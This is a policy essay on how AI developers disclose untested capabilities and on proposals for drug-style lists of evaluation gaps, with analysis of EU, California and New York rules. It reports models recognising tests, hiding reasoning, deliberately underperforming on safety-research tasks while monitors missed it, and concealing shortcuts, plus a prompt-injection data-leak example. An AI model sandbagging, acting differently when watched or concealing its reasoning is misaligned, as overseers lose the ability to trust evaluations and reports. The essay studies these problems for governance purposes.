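Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators ask the model to reach a file on a protected server in a simulated office network, and it fails. The developer does not test whether the model can attack the control systems of waterworks or power stations. Attacking those systems is an unassessed capability, meaning one that the developer did not test before release or tested without a clear result. Breaking into an office network may be one too, if the test was not good enough to give a clear result.

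### Why a failed test proves little

If a model passes a capability test, the developer knows it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have done a poor job of elicitation, meaning drawing the ability out. The Code requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that match the resources of people who might misuse the model, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks. These methods include better prompts, more computing time, extra tools and further training.

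One common problem is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may score zero on the network test because it declined to try. An attacker who got round the refusal with a clever prompt might still succeed. Evaluators therefore prefer to test a "helpful-only" version, which has not had this training.

The model may also need a better scaffold, which is the software around it that lets it run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. A model that loses track of its work after an hour might finish the same job if the scaffold recorded what it had tried. If the developer has published the model for download, an attacker could also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task.

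A model's chance of succeeding at least once also depends on the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the formula is the same as for a drug trial's chance of detecting a rare harm.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that five test attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 63% |
| 5% | 77% | 99% |
| 10% | 59% | over 99.9% |

With a success rate of 5%, the developer would probably see five failures, while an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The table overstates the danger when failures have consequences, since repeated failed break-ins might set off an alarm or lead the developer to close the account. It is more accurate when an attacker can work in private, for example by writing malicious code and testing it on a spare computer.

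More test attempts narrow the range of plausible success rates, but only for the set-up the evaluators used. After 60 failures in a row, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 5%. That bound doesn't apply to the same model with a better scaffold, just as trials in people with healthy kidneys can't reveal a harm that affects only patients with kidney disease.

### Models that recognise a test

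Test scenarios often look artificial, and a model that recognises one may act differently than it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported the results in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

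Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure alone does not show that the suspicion changed what the model did. But the evaluators had very few runs without that suspicion to compare with the rest.

Evaluators often learn of such suspicions from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The Institute also found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model may therefore recognise a test without revealing this in its written reasoning.

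Suspicion matters most in tests of behaviour, while in tests of ability the larger worry is that a model does worse than it could. OpenAI documented a case in November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks framed as research on making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

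OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause. The tasks were not dangerous-capability evaluations, so the result may not apply to such evaluations. Still, a request to attack a network could plausibly raise similar doubts, and evaluators who saw only the lower score would underestimate what the model can do.

### The AI Act's documentation duty

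Annex XI of the EU's AI Act lists what developers must record about general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. Section 2 adds duties for models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Developers of these models must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, the criteria, the metrics and "the methodology on the identification of limitations". The last item is the closest the annex comes to requiring an account of gaps, but it covers only how a developer looks for limitations, so a description of the red team's methods might satisfy it. It is also unclear whether the limitations are those of the model or of the tests. The developer in the example would have to record the failed break-in but could probably leave out the waterworks.

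The annex does not require developers to explain why they omitted a test or to promise to run it later. Article 53 requires them to keep the documentation up to date and to provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Companies that build products on a model get separate documents that should help them understand its capabilities and limitations, but the public has no right to see either set.

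These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, demand access to a model and order a recall (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

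The AI Office could make up for some of the annex's vagueness by using its power to request information. It could ask which kinds of cyberattack the developer had not tested, and the Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers. But the AI Office would have to think to ask, and the public might never see the response.

### The Model Report under the Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the market, it must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report.

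The chapter requires signatories always to consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk they must run evaluations that are at least state of the art, with open-ended testing to look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". A developer that skipped cyber testing altogether would therefore normally break its commitment, so the harder cases are gaps within a category, such as the waterworks.

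A careful reader could work out those gaps from the Model Report. The developer must explain its "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used". It must also report all relevant evaluation results, how it elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources the testers had. If the evaluators in the example had not fine-tuned the model, the AI Office should be able to tell. The developer also has to describe its risk scenarios, so the AI Office could notice if a scenario about a waterworks had no matching test.

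For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. These can expose a misleading score, but five samples may miss the problem. If the model refused the task in 30% of runs, five samples would have about a 17% chance of including no refusals. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

Signatories to the Code measure risk in tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and they must also leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the chance that testing did not bring out the model's full abilities, and for improvements in those abilities after the assessment. For example, if a model completed eight of the ten steps in a task, a cautious developer might treat it as able to complete all ten. The Code does not specify the size of the margin.

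Measure 7.2 comes closest to requiring an account of what nobody knows. The developer has to justify its claim that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. In the example, the developer might write that its conclusion would no longer hold if someone built a scaffold that let the model work for days without losing track. This would give the AI Office something specific to watch for.

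But the Code does not require a reason for each missing test. A developer has to defend its overall conclusion, and if it reduces its duties by treating the model as similar to an earlier, safe one, it has to justify that too. It could leave out the waterworks without comment if its general argument seemed sound.

The developer also doesn't have to schedule the missing test. After release, it must monitor the model and give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators might test attacks on control systems, but nobody has to ask them to. The developer must also update the Model Report when new evidence undermines its conclusions, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. This deadline applies to the report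 as a whole, whereas a drug plan sets a deadline for a specific study of a specific concern.

Most of this information stays between the developer and the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Whether anyone notices a gap therefore depends largely on the AI Office's staff. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They had assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

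### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

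The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the developer's assessments under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It only has to cover assessments that took place, so the developer in the example would summarise the office test and could leave out the waterworks. Fuller disclosure in line with the industry's best practice is "encouraged, but not required".

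The law's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what developers must disclose. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model's expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs the model step by step, the attack seems to fall outside that part of the definition. A developer could therefore comply without assessing this obvious kind of misuse.

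A developer that redacts part of its report must describe the kind of information it removed and justify removing it, as far as secrecy allows. It does not have to justify its decision not to run a test, so readers may learn less about that test than about one the developer ran and redacted.

SB 53 puts some indirect pressure on developers to admit gaps. A large developer must follow its own framework, so if it promised tests on industrial control systems, skipping them would be a violation. Anyone could compare the framework with the system card and spot the omission. But a developer can lower its risk of a violation by promising less in the framework.

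Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A claim that the model "cannot carry out cyberattacks", based only on the failed office test, might break this rule, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting only that its model failed the test.

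Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and they too cover only the assessments the developer has made.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register with the state. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Registration opened in November, and the attorney general announced a new unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

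*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets nearly the same duties as California's law. Developers must summarise the assessments they made, justify their redactions and not mislead. New York's maximum penalty for repeat violations is higher, at $3 million. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years, but the statement covers details such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what its models can do.

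New York's law goes further than California's in one provision, under which the office that implements the law may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The office might therefore be able to ask for information about missing tests without a new law.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer name what it did not test? | Must it give a reason? | Must it promise a later test by a date? |
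|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Applies; enforceable since August 2026 | No, but it must describe how it identifies limitations | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | Voluntary | No, but it must explain some uncertainties and how it ran its tests | Only for accepting the overall risk | No, but it must update some reports every six months |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No | Only for redactions | No |
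| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No | Only for redactions | No |

A drug company has to do all three for a gap on its list that needs a study.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

Developers sometimes report weaknesses in their tests that no law requires them to disclose. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it disclosed that the model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

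The remark is more informative than the standard statement in drug plans that trials were unlikely to detect certain reactions, because it compares this model with earlier ones. It is a reason to put less weight on Anthropic's behavioural tests of this model. But it identifies no specific capability that Anthropic failed to assess, and no way to find out whether the model behaves differently outside tests.

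In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google disclosed that a training run had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Evaluators who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, which helps readers judge how far to trust its monitoring.

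Developers' omissions are harder to identify. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table compared the Code's elicitation standard with what eight companies had reported about their 2025 models. It recorded, for example, that Anthropic had varied Claude Sonnet 4.5's computing budget in cyber evaluations. For some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had also reported "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

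*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that match each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code.

Both comparisons rely on what companies chose to publish. If a system card does not mention fine-tuning, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer never tried it or tried it and left it out. This matters because a low score after serious fine-tuning is much better evidence of safety than a low score without it.

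Readers can find some omissions by comparing a developer's successive system cards. Suppose the card for last year's model reported a test of attacks on control systems and this year's does not. The developer may have dropped the test because every new model now passes it, because it was too expensive, or because the result was embarrassing. The first explanation would mean the new model has the capability, and the second would mean nobody knows whether it does.

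## Drafting and enforcing a list of unassessed capabilities for AI models

Several proposals come close to requiring a list of unassessed capabilities. They differ mainly in what should happen when a developer cannot answer a question about its model. Some would require the work to stop, while others would allow a conditional release.

### What earlier proposals ask for

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley made the closest proposal. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that evaluators who cannot get a model to do a dangerous task usually conclude that it lacks the ability. They want developers to list the assumptions behind that conclusion and justify each one. For an existing model there are three:

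- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
- The evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's abilities.

The proposal also lists seven assumptions about predicting what future models will be able to do. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to stop the work. Outside experts would review developers' justifications for their assumptions, and developers would publish these justifications unless that was unsafe. Regulators could halt development if a developer gave no list of assumptions or justified it badly.

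This is stricter than the drug rule, under which PRAC can let a medicine onto the market while a required study addresses an open question. Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can yet justify some of the assumptions, especially for harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, so their rule, taken literally, would stop work on many high-risk models. That may be the right policy, but it leaves little use for due dates, which let work go ahead while questions are still open. The three assumptions would also be much the same for every model, so readers would learn less from them than from an entry such as "attacks on waterworks".

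*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with 20 experts about what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. The institute recommends requiring regulatory approval before a model goes on sale, with the burden of proof on the developer. Developers would also document the modifications they plan or can foresee, and regulators could require new evidence from them. The institute doubts that the FDA's methods would catch unexpected capabilities, because the FDA assesses products with narrow purposes. It suggests starting with light approval requirements and strong transparency rules, so that regulators can learn what to ask for.

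Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing plus a regulator's power to refuse the product. They argue that it works for drugs partly because regulators can identify the product, know most of the harms to look for and can see when a company runs a trial. They think AI currently meets these conditions poorly, though experiments with lighter rules might improve the fit. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation and sets out steps governments should take first.

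Even where the drug system fits well, companies are slow to do the follow-up work. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies (31%). EU companies had resolved about a fifth of their listed uncertainties after five years.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standard sets of safety tests. Only 72 (34%) came with an account of the risks they did not cover, and 170 (81%) tested only for known kinds of risk. Yu and colleagues recommend that the makers of every benchmark document its blind spots. A developer could then copy many of these gaps into its own list.

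### A sample list for an invented model

Suppose that the developer whose model failed to break into a simulated office network releases it on 1 March 2027. Customers use the model on the developer's servers, in 40 languages. They can fine-tune it, and they can set it to work as a team of agents, in which many copies of the model divide up a job. A list on the drug pattern might look like this:

| Entry | Reason for listing it | Test | Due date | Trigger and action |
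|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known risk: leaking private data after reading instructions hidden in a web page | It happened in 40 of 2,000 test runs | Repeat the 2,000 runs with a new filter | 31 March 2027 | If the rate is above 0.5%, the model must ask the user before it sends data anywhere |
| Potential risk: breaking into the control systems of a waterworks | The model completed eight of the ten steps in the office test | 200 attempts on a simulated waterworks, with the helpful-only version and a better scaffold | 15 April 2027 | After one success, only vetted security firms may use the model on networks |
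| Potential risk: helping a beginner to grow a dangerous virus | It matched specialists on written questions, but nobody has measured its help in a laboratory | A study of 280 beginners working with a harmless virus, half of them using the model | 30 September 2027 | If the model clearly helps, the developer blocks detailed laboratory advice for unvetted users |
| Missing information: teams of agents that work for more than a day | The longest test was eight hours with one agent, and long jobs may push early instructions out of the model's working memory | 500 three-day jobs in a copy of a company's systems | 31 May 2027 | After one seriously harmful result, teams must stop for human approval every eight hours |
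| Missing information: use after customers fine-tune the model | Further training can weaken refusals | Fine-tune 20 copies on ordinary customer data and repeat the refusal tests | 31 March 2027 | If any copy grants twice as many harmful requests as the original, the developer checks each customer's version before use |
| Missing information: use in 32 of the 40 languages | The developer trained the refusals mostly in English and tested them in eight languages | Native speakers write and check 300 harmful requests in each language | 30 April 2027 | If the model refuses fewer than 90% in a language, the developer adds a filter for that language or withdraws it |

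Some developers have already published something like the waterworks and virus entries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a capability threshold. A developer could turn such an announcement into a list entry by adding a test and a date.

The virus study has the latest due date because it depends on people learning laboratory work. If 5% of beginners succeed without the model and 15% with it, the researchers need about 137 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This uses the same formula as the painkiller's bleeding study.

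The triggers differ because the harms differ in severity. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which adapts drug monitoring to AI, recommends escalating according to the severity of incidents rather than their number. A single successful attack on a waterworks would be alarming, unlike a single badly handled request in Estonian.

The developer has never tested the model's advice on crossword puzzles either, but it leaves that entry off because it has no reason to worry about it. Under the drug template, the developer would also have to explain which suspected risks it had judged unimportant. AI companies rarely do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they excluded a risk, and the researchers'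 organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's policy.

The AI company Cohere said it excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves independently, because studies of whether these capabilities would arise and cause harm were too immature. A drug company could not leave a well-founded suspicion of harm out of its risk management plan for that reason alone.

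### What 500 clean test runs would show

Suppose the developer runs the 500 long jobs with teams of agents, and none ends in serious harm, such as the agents deleting a company's records. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. If customers give agent teams 10 million jobs a year, up to 60,000 of them could end in serious harm.

Even a much lower rate could be serious. If one job in 1,000 went badly wrong, the developer would have a 61% chance of seeing no such failure in 500 runs (0.999^500), and its customers would have about 10,000 of them a year.

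More runs would help, but only up to a point. At $50 of computing per job, 500 runs cost $25,000. To rule out more than ten cases in 10 million jobs, the developer would need about 3 million clean runs, costing $150 million.

The 0.6% also depends on how varied the test jobs were. Suppose the developer ran ten different jobs 50 times each, and that the harm always occurs on some kinds of job and never on others. Repeating a job then adds no information, so the developer has only ten independent observations. The share of affected jobs could be as high as 26%, the solution of (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05.

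The bound is sometimes too pessimistic, because evaluators often choose situations that encourage misbehavior, such as a job that the model can finish only by ignoring an instruction. If all 500 runs were of this kind, but only one in 200 real jobs is, the bound applies to 50,000 of the 10 million jobs. The maximum then falls from 60,000 cases to 300, provided that the model does not misbehave in the other jobs.

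Yu and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment, multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often people make such requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, about one request in 2,000 concerned self-harm and one in 700 concerned hate or toxicity. Although the refusal rates are similar, the adjusted rates differ sixfold, at roughly one in 90,000 requests for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate or toxicity.

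Neither calculation helps if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that evaluations ignoring this possibility are likely to become uninformative. Another 500 runs in the same artificial setting would not fix this.

The developer should therefore also check a random sample of real jobs after release. If reviewers read the records of 30,000 jobs and find no serious harm, the bound falls to one in 10,000, or 1,000 cases a year. But reviewers will miss some cases. If they would notice a proportion *s* of harmful results and find none in *n* jobs, the bound is about 3/(*n* × *s*), so reviewers who catch half can rule out only rates above one in 5,000, or 2,000 cases a year. Customers might object to strangers reading their records, so the developer would have to agree on the checks with them in advance.

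### No approved use, and no end of possible gaps

A drug company can limit its list to the approved indication, but an AI model has no approved indication. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem with two sets. K_relevant contains the capabilities and behaviours that matter in the settings under assessment, and K_assessed contains those that evaluators have adequately characterised. A complete list of gaps would include everything in K_relevant that is not in K_assessed, but nobody can write that list because nobody knows everything in K_relevant.

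The drug rule of listing a gap only when there is a reason to makes the task manageable, as in the sample list, but it misses surprises. Pfizer had little reason to list lung clots for tofacitinib in 2017, and AI developers will probably miss more. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators usually know where to look, for instance at the liver, while AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use.

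Developers might also have to list any untested use that makes up more than 1% of what customers do with a model, based on usage records, even if they have no reason to suspect a problem. EMA's template has a similarly loose ground for listing, which lets a company include long-term safety in children. The 1% rule would cover popular uses but miss rare and dangerous ones.

Companies that build on a model could also take responsibility for their own uses. Under the scheme in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), developers supply evidence of a model's capabilities and known limitations, and the organisations that deploy it must justify relying on it in their own setting. A hospital that wanted the model to decide which patients to see first would need its own evidence for that use. This would give the model something like a drug's indication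 for each use.

Finding unforeseen risks or behaviour requires open-ended searching, which few organisations commit to. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies between 0% and 10% on their processes for finding new kinds of risk. Only two of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A regulator could require each developer to spend a fixed share of its testing budget on open-ended searching, though there would be no guarantee of finding anything.

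Drug regulators have not solved the problem either. They rely heavily on monitoring after approval, and *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) argues for monitoring AI in the same way, citing the side effects of off-label drug use, which are nearly impossible to anticipate. *Beyond Training* (2026) also treats drug surveillance as the right model for tracking what released systems can do. It favours a reporting system run by the regulator, because the companies that deploy AI may have reasons to conceal problems.

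### Secrecy and the wish not to know

A published list could guide people who want to misuse a model. From the sample entry on languages, an attacker could infer that a harmful request might succeed in one of the 32 untested ones. But trying another language takes a minute and doesn't require the list, so publishing that entry adds little danger. The waterworks and virus entries are more sensitive, especially if they reveal test methods or partial successes.

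Developers could file the full list with a regulator and publish a shorter one. The public version might say only "attacks on critical infrastructure, potential risk, test due 15 April 2027", with the result added later in similarly general terms. Outside evaluators could confirm the unpublished details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, allows an outside party to vouch for details that would be unsafe to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. In one precedent for independent review, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR could publish without their approval.

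Developers could keep too much secret, as happens with Canada's drug plans. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), public reports on outside audits are inconsistent and, by some analyses, have become worse over time. A law should therefore set the minimum that developers must publish about each entry, including its due date and whether they have answered the question.

Developers may also prefer not to test for dangerous capabilities. In the sample list, a developer would lose customers if its model attacked the waterworks successfully even once in testing, and it could avoid that loss by skipping the test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) warns that policies and competition between developers can create perverse incentives in this kind of testing.

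Drug companies have a similar motive, but a trial is harder to hide. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies register their drugs before testing them on people, and that hospitals, funders and outside scientists take part in the work. An AI developer could run a test over a weekend and delete the result.

If the developer misses the due date for the waterworks test, the simplest remedy is to apply the restriction in the last column as though the model had succeeded, so that the developer gains nothing by delaying. Regulators could also require developers to register important tests before running them, as drug companies do with many safety studies, so that a missing result would be easy to notice. Neither measure would force a developer to list a gap, so outside evaluators would need the right to propose entries.

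A list also creates legal risk for developers. Experts convened by the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, saw this partly as an advantage, because documentation makes companies examine their own practices and gives authorities a legal basis for later enforcement (*FDA for AI*, 2024). But company lawyers may want the entries to be as vague as possible. Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by setting lower penalties for a gap that a developer listed and studied on time than for one it knew about and left out.

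### Models that change quickly and cannot be recalled

Results from the painkiller's study of patients with severe renal impairment were due almost six years after launch. AI developers replace their models much faster. Anthropic was offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and it released version 5.2 of both in November. If AI developers had due dates as distant as the drug company's, customers would have switched to newer models long before the results arrived.

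Most AI tests are also faster, and five of the six entries in the sample list are due within three months of release. For slow work such as the virus study, the entry should carry over to the next model's list until the developer answers it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning or a new scaffold can change a model's risks without clearly making it a new product. This rule would reduce that difficulty because every version would keep its predecessor's open entries, so regulators would not have to decide which versions are new products.

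Closed entries are harder to deal with, because a result for one AI model may not hold for the next, whereas a molecule stays the same and a good study of it remains useful for decades. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers note that developers are building some of the abilities that would undermine such an argument, because those abilities make models more useful. They want developers to state how long a conclusion stays valid and what behaviour would void it. The waterworks entry might end with "no success in 200 attempts; reopen if the model ever completes all ten steps of the office test".

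The comparison fails most clearly for models that people can download. A drug company can recall tablets from pharmacies, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, cannot retrieve the copies. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends requiring hosting sites to restrict or retire harmful models. That would prevent new downloads but not affect copies already on people's computers.

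Almost every action in the last column of the sample list depends on the model running on the developer's servers. If users can download the model, the developer cannot vet them, withdraw a language or make agents wait for approval, and users can fine-tune away the refusals. An assessment due after release could then lead only to a warning. Developers should therefore close the most serious entries before they publish the weights, perhaps by first offering the model on their own servers for a few months. This would delay downloadable models, which many researchers and small companies depend on, so it makes sense only for harms severe enough to justify the delay.

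Drug regulators also get much of their influence from their power to refuse a medicine. Carpenter and Ezell explain that companies run more tests than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. Companies also want to keep the regulator's trust for their next product. Most AI authorities, including the EU's AI Office, cannot refuse a model release.

Governments can slow releases even without a licensing system. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the government's moves excessive, and industry leaders complained that the moves were ad hoc. With an agreed list, both sides would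 know in advance which results would justify a restriction, though the list would not end such disputes.

### Three ways to impose the duty

Governments could require a list through a disclosure rule, a new term in the EU Code of Practice or a condition of release.

| Option | What the developer must do | Who checks the list | What happens if it is poor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Publish a list with reasons and dates | Mostly outsiders, after release | Fines for omissions or false statements | A vague list may satisfy the law |
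| Term in the Code of Practice | Add the list to the Model Report | The AI Office | Questions, then possibly fines or a recall under the AI Act | Companies can refuse to sign |
| Condition of release | Get the list accepted first | A regulator with the power to refuse | The model stays off the market | It needs a new law and many expert staff |

#### A disclosure rule

A disclosure rule is probably the easiest to pass. California and New York already require large developers to publish reports on their models, so legislators could add a section on missing tests. Researchers and journalists could then check whether developers met their due dates. The rule would work best if it prescribed the columns of the table, because a developer asked only to "describe limitations" could reuse the same paragraph for every model.

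However, nobody would have to approve the list, and a developer could comply with a poor one. Federal law might also displace a state rule. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress could put the duty into that bill or into the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The Act's full name includes "National Transparency" and "Independent Evaluation".

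#### A term in the Code of Practice

Signatories to the EU Code already send the AI Office a Model Report. A revision to the Code could require them to name each relevant gap in that report, explain it and set a date for closing it, so that experts at the Office would read the list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes records that companies can use to monitor a model after release, including records of how companies have integrated it and how people use the resulting applications, as well as incident reports. Developers could use the same records to find gaps to add to the list.

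Reviewing the lists should be manageable if few companies are involved. The review of DeepMind's argument took six people one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. If 15 companies each released two models a year, reviewing them at that rate would take ten full-time staff. Reviewing 300 models would take 100 people, as many as the Code's lead drafters wanted for the Commission's entire AI safety unit. The AI Office would then have to review many lists more briefly or concentrate on the riskiest models.

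Other companies could follow Meta in staying outside the Code if its terms became too demanding. The AI Office could ask non-signatories for the same information under the AI Act, but it would have to ask each company separately. The public might also see little of the lists, so the Code would need to require a short public version of each.

#### A condition of release

Under the third option, the developer could not release a model until a regulator had accepted its list. This option is the closest to the drug system, and it would let the regulator require the developer to add missing entries while the developer still had a strong reason to cooperate. Governments could introduce the requirement gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path on which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments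 and perhaps eventually need approval. Developers could likewise file the list at first and later need a regulator to accept it.

The political prospects for licensing AI models in the United States are uncertain. In July 2026 the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). But Senate negotiators were considering a power to block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. Any licensing law would also have to survive constitutional challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines these challenges and considers the approval systems for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as possible templates.

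The best starting point is probably a term in the EU Code combined with a public list, because the AI Office already receives the reports and can impose penalties. Making release conditional on the list is more burdensome, but justified where a later correction would be impossible, especially for downloadable models with an unresolved entry about mass harm. Regulators would need practice in judging lists before they could sensibly refuse one, and the Code term and public list would give them some.

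Carpenter and Ezell describe how US drug regulation grew in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies have had to prove effectiveness since 1962. Crises prompted some of these changes. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this gradual approach may suit AI badly, because the most severe harms could create conditions that are hard to escape.
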